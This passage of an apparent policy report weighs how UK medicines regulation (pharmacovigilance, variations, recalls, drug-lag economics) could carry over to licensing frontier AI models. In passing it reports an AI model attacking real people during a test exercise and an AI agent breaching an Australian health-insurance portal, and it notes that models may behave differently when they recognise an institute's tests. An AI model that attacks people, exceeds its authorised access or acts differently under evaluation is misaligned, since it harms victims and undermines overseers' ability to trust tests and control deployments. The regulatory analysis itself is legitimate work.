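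The assessment is mostly about what the chatbot writes. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000, and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Companies that use a model internally, or offer it only outside mainland China, do not need to register.

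### Whether Britain could rely on these assessments

A British authority would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks when the developer supplies it on stated terms, and none of the three systems decides this. China's is the most similar in form, because officials can stop a launch, but the least similar in substance, because a chatbot could pass by avoiding politics and still be very good at breaking into hospital networks. The EU requires roughly the right assessment, but the developer makes it. The American order is mainly about measuring hacking ability and giving defenders a head start, so a model that has been through the process has not necessarily met any standard.

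The order's national purpose is a larger obstacle than its narrow scope. A drug that damages the liver in Ohio will also damage it in Leeds, but the harm from a model that is good at hacking depends partly on whose software has been fixed. American officials could sensibly agree to a release once American hospitals had fixed their systems, even if British hospitals were still exposed. The UK could therefore use an American measurement of what the model can do, but it would have to judge for itself whether those capabilities were acceptable in Britain.

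The MHRA already uses findings from foreign inspections while making its own judgement about whether to approve a medicine. Whether a factory keeps its equipment sterile is a question of fact, so an inspector's findings are useful even to a regulator that would weigh the medicine's benefits differently. An AI regulator could similarly rely on foreign evaluations of a model's capabilities and still decide for itself whether to approve the release.

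A British authority would also have trouble getting the reports. An American drug company can give the MHRA the FDA's reviews, but an AI developer may not have the NSA's classified assessment, and could not pass it on if it did. Britain and the United States share a lot of intelligence, so their officials could probably arrange access. But if the authority refused a developer a UK licence because of a secret foreign report, the developer would have little chance of contesting the decision.

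The timing of the American review is also unclear. Tech Policy Press points out that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. An authority that planned to wait for the American review before starting its own work could not draw up a timetable.

European reports are more promising because the developer writes them and could send the British government a copy. Parliament could require developers to do this on the same day they send the report to the AI Office, at almost no extra cost. But Britain would have the company's report without the European regulator's assessment of it, and recognition saves time by letting a regulator read someone else's assessment.

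Checking that the product is the same is in one way easier for AI than for medicines. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the file containing a model's weights, and changing a single number in the file produces a different hash. Two authorities could compare hashes and confirm in minutes that they had tested the same weights. However, a deployment also includes filters, instructions and access rules, which may differ between countries. Testers may also have had a version without safeguards, or one that the developer later trained further. An authority would need a record of the whole configuration, much as the MHRA asks for a list of differences between the foreign and British applications.

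Chinese models pose a particular problem because the product registered in China is usually an online service with filters for Chinese users. British users and companies often download the weights and run them without those filters, so the Chinese authorities may never have assessed the product that reaches Britain. A UK authority would have to test these models itself. It could do so without anybody's permission once the weights were public, but by then it would be too late to prevent the release.

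The events of September 2026 are the main reason to be careful about trusting the American process. The White House wanted its own review to come first. That isn't objectionable in itself, since recognition of medicines also starts after the foreign regulator has finished. But with medicines, the British regulator then receives the product and the reports from a company that wants a British licence. In September, AISI had to wait for a model that American organisations were already using, and there was no published rule on when it would get access. The June directive was broader still, since its ban on all foreign nationals would on its face have included AISI's British testers.

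The request lasted only weeks, and the two countries' institutes have worked well together in the past. In late 2024 AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, each running its own tests and sharing the results. Their staff probably trust one another as much as MHRA and FDA assessors do. A British authority's problem would be that the White House could overrule the American staff and influence whether developers sent their models to London.

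Joint testing would suit AI better than recognition, partly because of speed. If a British authority had begun a 60-day recognition procedure on the day GPT-5.4 came out in the United States, GPT-5.5 would have replaced that model 11 days before the procedure ended. A joint review would run before the American release. CAISI might concentrate on cyber tests that use classified knowledge of attacks, and AISI on safeguards, and each would repeat a sample of the other's work.

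Repeating a sample of a foreign regulator's tests is also much easier for AI than for medicines. The MHRA could not rerun a vaccine trial with 43,000 people to check the FDA's conclusions, so it has to trust them or examine the data. An AI authority could rerun many automated tests overnight and rely less on its partner's honesty, but only if it had access to the model.

Using partners' results could save a lot of staff time. If assessing each model took about two person-years and partners' results halved that for 40 models a year, about 40 specialists would be free for other work, such as assessing Chinese open-weight models that no friendly government had tested before release.

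A joint review would not bring models to Britain if their developers chose not to apply. Few models currently reach the UK late, so it does not yet have the launch problem it has with medicines, but a slow approval process could create one. Sharing tests with the Americans would limit that risk, because a developer that had already prepared a model for CAISI would have little more to do to satisfy a British authority.

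### If other countries relied on AISI

Many governments have fewer AI specialists than Britain, and some might want to base their own decisions on AISI's assessments. In medicines, Australia and Singapore already accept MHRA assessments as a basis for shorter reviews. In AI, an international network of government testing bodies has existed since 2024. Its members include Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea, and they have already run joint testing exercises.

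AISI is a plausible reference body because of its staff, budget and early access to models. However, it does not make approval decisions, so a foreign government could use its findings but would have no British approval to recognise. AISI would also need developers' permission to share confidential results, and developers might refuse if they thought details of a jailbreak would leak. Its findings might not apply to the released model either, because developers often change the versions it tests before release.

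AISI's reputation has also suffered somewhat, because Mythos 5 attacked real people during a July 2026 exercise that was part of AISI's own tests. Before sending it models or relying on its results, foreign partners would reasonably ask how the institute had changed its controls. But AISI published an investigation of the model's behaviour, and reporting its own failures makes it easier to trust than a testing body that has never disclosed any.

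Britain could gain bargaining power with developers if other countries relied on its assessments. A developer might decide that UK approval alone was not worth the trouble. If the same assessment also gave it a shorter review in Canada, Japan and Australia, it would have much more to lose by skipping Britain. The Access Consortium similarly appeals to drug companies because its five modest markets are worth more together than any one of them is alone.

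If AISI missed a dangerous ability, every country that had copied its conclusion would miss it too. The MHRA does not accept approvals that themselves relied on another regulator, and the same rule would be a useful precaution for AI. Having at least two institutes design tests independently would be better still, because a model that has learned to recognise one institute's tests may behave differently in another's.

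## Monitoring, changes and withdrawal after authorisation

The evidence for approval comes mostly from trials, whether the MHRA does its own assessment or relies on a foreign one. After approval, many more people take the medicine, including people who are older, sicker or on other drugs. The law therefore requires the company to keep monitoring for harm (pharmacovigilance) and allows the MHRA to change or end the licence.

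### What a licence holder still owes

To get a licence, a company must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists the medicine's known and suspected risks and the groups for whom evidence is missing, such as pregnant women, and sets out what the company will do about each. Often a warning in the leaflet is enough, but sometimes the company has to run a new study after launch.

The company must appoint a qualified person to oversee safety monitoring, and it must search medical journals for reports about its product. It must tell the MHRA about any suspected serious reaction, in Britain or abroad, within 15 days of learning of it. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills or disables someone, puts them in hospital or causes a birth defect. The limit is 90 days for other suspected reactions in the UK. The company has to pass on a doctor's suspicion even if it disagrees, because the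 MHRA may already have similar reports that make a doubtful case more credible.

Companies also write periodic safety updates, which weigh the new evidence against the medicine's benefits. These are normally due every six months for the first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Companies must report anything that could change the benefit-risk balance without waiting for the next update.

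Everyone else can report through the Yellow Card scheme, which Dunlop's Committee on Safety of Drugs started in 1964 by asking doctors to post in a card when they suspected a reaction. Patients, nurses and pharmacists can now report too, mostly online, and nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. The MHRA usually estimates that only about 10% of serious reactions and 2 to 4% of others are reported, so the number of Yellow Cards does not show how common a side effect is.

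Assessors can still look for a medicine that attracts an unusual share of one kind of report. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

Ratio = share of this medicine's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of all other medicines' reports that mention it

If 30 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention liver damage, and 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs do, the ratio of the two shares is 3% ÷ 1% = 3. A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Under-reporting does not matter much as long as it affects both shares about equally, but a newspaper story about one drug can distort the comparison.

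### The AstraZeneca clots

About 12,000 people had received the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in the trials that supported its first authorisation. The vaccine turned out to cause a rare syndrome that combines blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The combination is unusual because people who lack platelets tend to bleed.

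In the UK the reported rate eventually settled at about 16 cases per million first doses, or one in 63,000. The chance of seeing even one case in the trials was therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.000016)^12,000 ≈ 17%

By the rule of three, the investigators would have had to vaccinate about 190,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. To expect five cases, which might have been enough to show a pattern, they would have needed more than 300,000 vaccinated people and a control group.

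Mass vaccination reached those numbers within weeks. Denmark and Norway paused the vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots, and a week later the MHRA said it was reviewing five British cases.

| MHRA data | Doses given | Cases | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 March | 11 million | 5 (brain only) | 0.5 |
| Up to 24 March | 18.1 million | 30 | 1.7 |
| Up to 31 March | 20.2 million | 79 | 3.9 |

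The reported rate of clots after vaccination rose eightfold in a fortnight because the first count left out clots elsewhere in the body, doctors had learned what to look for, and the clots took a week or more to appear. By mid-May the rate was about 12 per million first doses.

To judge whether the vaccine was responsible, assessors compared the number of reports with the number of cases they would expect without it. Suppose clots in the brain's veins affect about 10 people per million a year, which is within the range of published estimates. Among 20 million people, that makes about 15 cases in any four weeks, and only a small minority of those patients would also have low platelets. The MHRA had 44 reports of brain clots with low platelets. Researchers in Germany and Norway then found unusual platelet-activating antibodies in patients' blood, which explained how a vaccine could cause clots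 and low platelets together.

On 18 March the MHRA advised people to keep getting vaccinated, but to seek medical help for a headache that lasted more than four days. On 7 April it said that the link was a strong possibility, that 19 of the 79 patients had died, and that anyone who had suffered this reaction should not have a second dose. The same day, the committee that advises ministers on vaccination recommended offering healthy people under 30 a different vaccine, and a month later it extended this to healthy people under 40.

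The age limits made sense because the benefit varied with age even more than the risk did. A University of Cambridge team estimated that, at roughly that spring's infection rate, vaccinating 100,000 people in their sixties would prevent 14.1 intensive-care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 0.2 serious clots. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots. The MHRA never suspended the vaccine, and for older people suspension would probably have done more harm than the clots.

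### Variations, suspensions and recalls

A company that wants to change a medicine, its factory or its licence terms needs a variation. For a trivial change, such as dropping a factory it no longer uses, it can make the change first and notify the MHRA within a year. For a somewhat larger change, it must notify the MHRA and wait 30 days. A change that could significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy, such as a new indication, needs approval first, usually on a timetable of 60 to 90 days. A new strength or a new way of taking the medicine generally needs much the same assessment as a new product. In an emergency, the company can restrict a medicine's use at once and file the paperwork afterwards.

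The MHRA can also vary, suspend or revoke a licence against the company's wishes if it thinks the medicine is harmful, does not work, or no longer does more good than harm. The company normally gets to argue its case first, but the MHRA can suspend a licence immediately when safety requires it.

Most recalls concern a defective batch. The MHRA ranks recalls by urgency and states whether each one stops at pharmacies or also covers medicine that patients have at home.

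Occasionally the MHRA recalls a medicine because of a risk from the medicine itself. In March 2023 it recalled cough medicines containing pholcodine, which British patients had taken since the 1950s. A French study had found that people who took pholcodine in the year before an operation were more likely to have a severe allergic reaction to muscle relaxants used in anaesthesia. Monitoring patients while they had coughs would not have revealed this, because the reaction came months later and was to a different drug.

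### Reporting AI incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

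Even if the breach happened on 30 June and the government heard about it on 1 September, the gap was 63 days, more than four times the 15-day limit for reporting a serious drug reaction. The comparison may be a little unfair to OpenAI, because a drug company's 15 days start only when it learns of the reaction. But drug companies also have a duty to look for reactions. An AI rule would need a similar duty, or a developer could put off its reporting deadline by not reading its agents' logs.

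Fifteen days would be far too long when an agent may still have someone's password. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets shorter limits for the worst cases, with two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A British rule could copy those limits and add a duty to warn the victim immediately. Medicines law hardly needs that duty because the patient usually knows about a reaction before the company does, but an agent's developer may well know about an incident before the victim does.

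Like drug companies, the developer should also have to report incidents that happen abroad, because an agent that breaks into a portal in Australia could do the same in the UK.

An AI version of the Yellow Card would be useful, but it would miss many incidents. Someone who falls ill after a vaccination knows which vaccine they had, and the NHS has a record of it, but a hospital whose files have been locked by criminals rarely knows whether the criminals used AI, let alone which model. The authority would depend mainly on developers' logs, so it would need the power to inspect them, serious penalties for concealment, and a safe way for employees to report incidents their employer had not disclosed.

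The reporting ratio could help detect accidental harms. If 3% of the reports about one coding agent concerned deleted files, compared with 1% for its rivals, the difference would need investigating. The ratio would be less useful for deliberate misuse, because a popular jailbreak can cause hundreds of incidents in a day and none once the developer has blocked it. The authority also could not wait for cases to accumulate, as the MHRA did in March 2021, because a single AI incident could shut several hospitals. Developers should therefore have to report near misses, and the authority should investigate each one.

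Risk management plans carry over more easily. A developer would list the abilities that worried it and the questions its tests had left open, then say how it would monitor each. But six months between safety updates is too long when a model may not stay in use for that long. An update one month after release and every three months after that would be more sensible.

### Model updates as variations

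A developer can change a hosted model overnight without its customers noticing. The medicines categories suggest how an authority might sort these changes.

| Change to a medicine | Duty | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an unused factory | Act, then notify | Fixing a fault in the chat window |
| Minor manufacturing change | Notify, then wait | Adding a tool that can only read a public database |
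| New indication | Get approval first | Letting an agent act on the open internet, or loosening a filter |
| New strength | Fresh assessment | Releasing a newly trained model |

New tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, so they deserve closer scrutiny than they might seem to need. The danger comes from the combination, as it did when patients who had taken pholcodine were given muscle relaxants during general anaesthesia.

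A developer should be able to tighten a safeguard first and explain later, as with an urgent safety restriction, but should need approval to loosen one, even if it calls the change a correction for excessive refusals. A hasty new filter could block a security team responding to an attack, but the developer can reverse a bad filter within hours.

Small changes also add up. If ten minor updates each multiplied a model's success rate at some attack by 1.1, together they would multiply it by 2.6. The authority should therefore compare each update with the last version it tested fully, and ask for a new assessment once the total difference is large enough.

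### Withdrawing a hosted model and released weights

Withdrawing a hosted model is quicker than recalling a drug. Anthropic showed this in June 2026, when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the American export directive. An authority could usually ask for less, such as disabling one tool, cutting off one group of users or going back to the previous version. Some customers would still suffer, as patients do when a medicine runs short, so a hospital that relied on a model would need a fallback.

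None of this works once a developer has released the weights. If a manufacturer recalls 100,000 packs of tablets and gets 99% of them back, it has removed about 99% of the danger, and people will use up or throw away the remaining 1,000 packs. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it, 1,000 copies would remain, and people could make another 100,000 from any one of them within days. Weights do not expire, nobody has a complete list of who holds them, and they run without any connection to the developer.

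The authority could still order British cloud companies and download sites to remove the model, and could warn hospitals about the weaknesses the model was good at finding. But the developer has no logs of what people do with their own copies, so it can't report most incidents, and releasing a safer version does not replace the old one on an attacker's computer.

An authority should therefore approve open weights only if it is prepared for the decision to be permanent. Its assessment would have to allow for years of better tools and further training by outsiders. One sensible precaution would be to require the developer to host the model for several months first, so that monitoring could reveal problems while withdrawal was still possible. This test would be incomplete, because users of a hosted service usually can't remove the model's safeguards or retrain it as they like.

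### The AI Airlock

The MHRA already faces these problems on a smaller scale in hospitals. It regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device, so the product needs no marketing authorisation. Makers of higher-risk devices must satisfy an approved body, an organisation that checks devices against the rules, while makers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, generally declare their own compliance. Many AI products are in Class I, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body the MHRA set up in September 2025, concluded that this leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

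The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where officials and developers try out rules on real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications, over the year to March 2026. Four of the seven took part only in simulation workshops, so the findings are suggestive at best.

TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Without active guardrails, about 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of output beyond the product's intended purpose, which can mean straying from documentation towards clinical advice. With guardrails, the figure was 20%. These percentages don't measure how many of those notes could have hurt anyone.

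One guardrail, meant to stop people from manipulating the model, reduced this drift in simulations but had no significant effect in real use, because the doctors were not trying to manipulate it. Another, which removes invented content, worked both in simulations and in real use. The developer of a public chatbot could easily make the opposite mistake by testing it with polite users when some of its real users will be attackers.

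Doctors are supposed to catch the errors that remain. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, meaning roughly one item in 90 was wrong. Workshop participants thought users might check less carefully as they came to trust a product this reliable, and suggested tracking how long doctors spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it. An authority that accepts human supervision as a safeguard for AI agents should demand similar figures, since people who approve agents' actions all day probably get careless too.

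In the Airlock, MHRA also found that the type of technical change does not determine how much a change matters, so a fixed table of variations may misclassify some changes. For example, DeepX AI helps to sort skin lesions that may be cancer, and removing the step in which a clinician confirms the result could alter the risk even if the model stayed the same. Features that seem harmless individually can also matter in combination. Workshop participants began to see a weight-loss product as a medical device once it combined blood results reviewed by a clinician, a long memory and personalised advice. A table like the one above is still useful for sorting applications, but the authority would need the power to move a change into a stricter category.

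Some medical products run on another company's general-purpose model, which can change in ways that are hard for the device maker to trace to a particular update. Requiring frontier developers to announce changes would help device makers, even if no approval were required.

### Changes agreed in advance

For devices, the MHRA's main way of handling frequent updates is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and an approved body reviews the plan. Changes within the plan then do not need full recertification. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) explains that draft regulations published in May would give these plans a legal basis, and are expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect from June 2027. The plans would not be available for Class I devices, which include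 much medical software.

NHS England's tool for summarising hospital discharge notes served as a detailed example for the Airlock. Its plan covered changes to prompts, reference data, monitoring and even the underlying model. For each type of change, the plan set out a trigger, the evidence required and a human who had to sign it off. The team used the same measures, such as how often the tool invented facts or left something out, for everyday monitoring and for deciding on changes. If a new version missed a threshold, the change could not go ahead.

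A frontier developer could use such a plan for routine work on safeguards. It might retrain a misuse filter every week without seeking approval each time, provided that the filter still blocked a set share of attacks and outside testers could verify this. This would be much better than submitting 50 applications a year.

The NHS plan would be a poor way to approve a new frontier model. The NHS team could list the likely failures beforehand because it is well known what a discharge summary should contain, but a new general-purpose model may have an ability that nobody thought to set a threshold for. Under the plan, a change of underlying model could count as major or minor, depending partly on whether the new model came from the same family, but for frontier models it is safer to treat every such change as major.

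### Learner plates for medical AI

The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. It proposed staged authorisation, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026) likens to the L-plates used by British learner drivers. A new model would start work under close supervision and tight guardrails, and its maker would get fuller authorisation after showing that the model was safe in real use. HTN adds that the early users might be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI.

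The Commission also wanted continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a public way to look up safety information about particular AI devices, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Publishing incidents is a good idea for a tool that misreads scans, but a detailed account of a jailbreak in a general-purpose model would have to wait until the developer had fixed it.

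Like a conditional marketing authorisation, staged authorisation lets patients benefit while evidence is still being collected, but it depends more on who uses the product and who supervises them. The Airlock's finding about trust is a problem for that supervision. A clinician supervising a model that is right 99% of the time may stop checking its output, whereas a driving instructor stays alert because learners make obvious mistakes. A trial period with no reported problems would then be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

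On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, but it did not commit to introducing L-plates soon. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) says only that the government will explore staged pathways. The firmer promises were draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026, a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, and a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027. The MHRA also opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, on monitoring devices after release.

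Narayan, who had likened AI to the internet in February, was among those who issued the announcement. The government is evidently willing to consider authorisation in stages, at least for AI that treats patients. This is better evidence about British politics than about whether the method would work for a frontier model. Hospitals can supervise their staff, compare the AI's output with a doctor's and trace the patients affected. Their staff are also unlikely to try to turn the product into a weapon, as some users of a frontier model might.

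ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from a University of Cambridge initiative, argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough, because safety also depends on who is using it, where and for what purpose. This supports licensing a deployment rather than a model. But the device rules apply only when a product has a medical purpose. According to HTN, the MHRA does not regulate some products that only transcribe or summarise consultations, and an ordinary chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use is normally outside the device rules as well. A hospital's diagnostic tool could therefore carry L-plates while the general-purpose model underneath it remained on sale to everyone else without them.

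## The costs of approving too early and too late

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to do more harm than good, or it can delay or refuse one that would have helped people. Better evidence makes both mistakes rarer, but with the same evidence, a regulator can reduce the risk of one only by increasing the risk of the other. For example, refusing every application would prevent the approval of any harmful drug, but it would also keep every helpful one from patients. Approving a new product provisionally, under close supervision, is a way to hedge between the two mistakes.

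### Why officials fear approving a harmful drug more

When a drug injures people, doctors can often identify the drug and the patients. Other patients die of their disease while a good drug waits for approval, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard".

Politicians respond to the injuries they can see. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman (1977) quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complaining that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals for the agency to count, but that his staff could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve. FDA staff also told Seidman about a colleague who distrusted everything drug companies told him, thought there were enough drugs already, and could block new heart and circulation drugs. The agency approved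 none of these between 1968 and 1972.

The pressure can reverse when patients organise. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments.

An AI authority might face a different balance of blame. Attacks are hard to trace to a particular model, so the official who approved the model could escape criticism. A developer whose model is on hold, however, knows what it is losing and will complain loudly, and its British customers can see Americans using the product. The authority might therefore approve models too readily, at least until investigators traced a disaster to one it had approved.

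### A rule for deciding whether to wait

A hold on a product is worth imposing when:

*p* × *H* > *b* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the hold reveals and prevents a harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *b* is the benefit lost per day, and *d* is the number of days. The value of *p* is lower than the chance that the product is dangerous, because somebody also has to find the danger during the hold and act on it. If nobody runs any tests, *p* is close to zero however dangerous the product is.

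Suppose a new medicine would save two lives a day, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden side effect that would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed. Another 60 days of study would have an even chance of finding the side effect if it exists, so *p*, the chance that the study finds one, is 2.5%. The hold would save 25 lives on average but lose the 120 that the medicine would have saved in that time, so the regulator should approve it now. If the medicine treated a milder condition, and its benefit was equivalent to saving one life every ten days, the hold would lose the equivalent of only six lives and would be worthwhile.

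Suppose a new AI model would bring British users £3m a day more in benefits than existing models do. Testers think a 60-day hold on its release would have a 2% chance of preventing a wave of cyberattacks costing £2bn, and a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe costing £500bn. These figures are all invented.

| | Medicine, deadly disease | Medicine, mild condition | Model, ordinary attacks only | Model, including catastrophe |
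|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost per day | 2 lives | 0.1 lives | £3m | £3m |
| Cost of a 60-day hold | 120 lives | 6 lives | £180m | £180m |
| Expected harm prevented | 25 lives | 25 lives | £40m | £540m |
| Hold? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The decision to hold or release the model depends almost entirely on the chance that a hold would prevent a catastrophe. The hold breaks even if that chance is about one in 3,600. Testers can't measure it by running the model a few thousand times, because estimating it requires a judgement about what one release would do to the world. Two sensible experts could easily put it at one in 500 and one in 50,000, so the first would hold the model and the second would release it.

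Anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use the formula to justify holding any model indefinitely. One safeguard is to apply the rule again to each extra month. If the first 30 days of testing provide three-quarters of the £540m in expected protection, they are worth £405m and cost £90m. The next 30 days add £135m for another £90m, so they are still worthwhile. If a third month would add only £40m, the authority should not extend the hold. It should also have to explain how the catastrophe might happen and which test could reveal it.

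Reversibility matters because *H* should include only the damage done before somebody can stop it. Suppose the £2bn of harm from ordinary attacks would build up evenly over 100 days, but the developer of a hosted model would notice and block the attackers after five. The harm falls to £100m, and the expected benefit of the hold, leaving aside the catastrophe, falls from £40m to £2m. The harm from an open-weight model would not fall in this way, so the same authority could reasonably approve the hosted version and hold the weights.

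Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die in the second month of a hold on a drug that is approved in the third, and criminals may attack a hospital while its security team waits for a better model.

### Peltzman, Wardell and the drug lag

After thalidomide, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that new drugs worked and tightened controls on human testing. Economists and doctors have argued ever since about whether the law did more good than harm.

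The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in 1973. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been wasting money on useless new drugs, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors found out. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and saw little difference. The number of new drugs, however, had dropped sharply after the law passed. As Seidman summarises the results, the law saved consumers about $100m a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300m to $400m through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50m through weaker competition.

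At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had started before 1962, although Peltzman's calculations had allowed for this. It also said he should have counted only important new drugs, whose numbers had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that deciding which drugs were important was highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, objected to using sales as a measure of whether drugs worked, since they often reflected prescriptions for drugs that experts thought doctors should rarely use.

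Nelson was hostile to Peltzman, but this objection was good. Peltzman's method assumes that doctors learn fairly quickly which drugs work, but useless treatments have stayed popular for decades. His figures are better evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs than that it left patients worse off.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, reviewing the medical evidence for most of them one by one. He concluded that Britain had gained by getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered little from the extra side effects. The FDA took his work more seriously than Peltzman's economic analysis. In 1974 the director of its Bureau of Drugs, appearing beside Wardell at another hearing, retracted the agency's earlier statements about the drug lag.

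Dunlop's voluntary committee reviewed new drugs in Britain from 1964, so Wardell's comparison is an argument for quicker and more flexible review rather than for no review. He also wanted closer monitoring of drugs after approval.

Peltzman told the senators that the drugs missing from America included practolol, a heart medicine already on sale in Britain. Two years later its maker, ICI, withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and caused fatal abdominal scarring in others. The American delay had probably harmed heart patients who could not tolerate the alternative, but it also protected some patients from practolol's side effects.

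### What faster review gained and risked

From 1992, American drug companies paid the FDA fees in return for decisions within set times. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound, because they had attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

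This estimate of the harm was probably still too low, because it relied on side effects that people had reported to the FDA, which implied about 1,350 deaths from the painkiller Vioxx. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues used the medical records of Californian patients to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of those cases were fatal and each person who died lost 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of about 620,000 years, twice the largest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews.

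An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths from Vioxx as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept the drug off the market. The fees that funded faster reviews may well have done more good than harm. But one bad approval of a popular drug can wipe out the benefit of years of good decisions, so an agency's average record is weak evidence of whether it is careful enough. It would be even weaker evidence for an authority that approved frontier models.

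Deadlines may also make bad approvals more likely. In a Harvard study of drugs approved since 1993, reported by the trade magazine MM+M, 14% of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. The FDA disputed the finding, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Harder cases may also take longer to review, so the deadline may not be the cause.

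*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health. It also identified a harm of delay that earlier studies had missed. People waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unregulated ones, which may be useless or dangerous. Similarly, British users who could not get a model awaiting approval might download an open-weight one that nobody had assessed.

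### Different thresholds for different diseases

Drug trials are usually designed so that a drug that does nothing has no more than a 2.5% chance of looking effective. Regulators generally apply the same limit whether the disease is mild or fatal.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the limit would be if it reflected the harm from each mistake. Leaving out the cost of the trial itself, they minimised:

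Expected cost = chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it anyway × harm from its side effects + chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it × harm from leaving the disease untreated

They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using American data on death and disability, and gave every drug's side effects a score of 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer, which scored 0.71, therefore counted as about ten times as bad per patient as approving a useless one.

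| Disease | Severity | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Best number of patients in each trial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Trials for the deadliest diseases should be smaller, because every extra patient delays the drug for everyone else. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the optimal false-positive rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer drugs. On these figures, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

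The exact percentages are less certain than the general point. The calculation assumes that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If regulators announced they would accept a 28% chance of approving an ineffective cancer drug, companies would presumably submit more of them, and the assumption would fail. Side effects also vary widely between drugs.

An AI authority could reasonably borrow the principle and require less evidence before giving a model to hospital security teams during an attack than before releasing it to everyone. The formula would not transfer, because it multiplies a fixed harm per patient from a bad approval by the number of patients, whereas one user out of 100 million could do most of the damage a model ever causes.

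### Whether approval creates trust

Studies of drug lag mostly count the lives and money lost to delay. Approval may also have a benefit that these studies leave out, because people are more willing to use a product when a regulator has made the seller test it properly.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models approval as a game between a company and a regulator. Neither knows exactly how good the product is. The company can submit it, withdraw it or pay for another experiment, and both sides see the result. Because the regulator has a higher standard than the company, the company runs experiments it would otherwise skip. Customers then face less uncertainty about the products that reach the market, so they buy more and switch more readily to better ones. This can happen even if approval hardly improves the average product.

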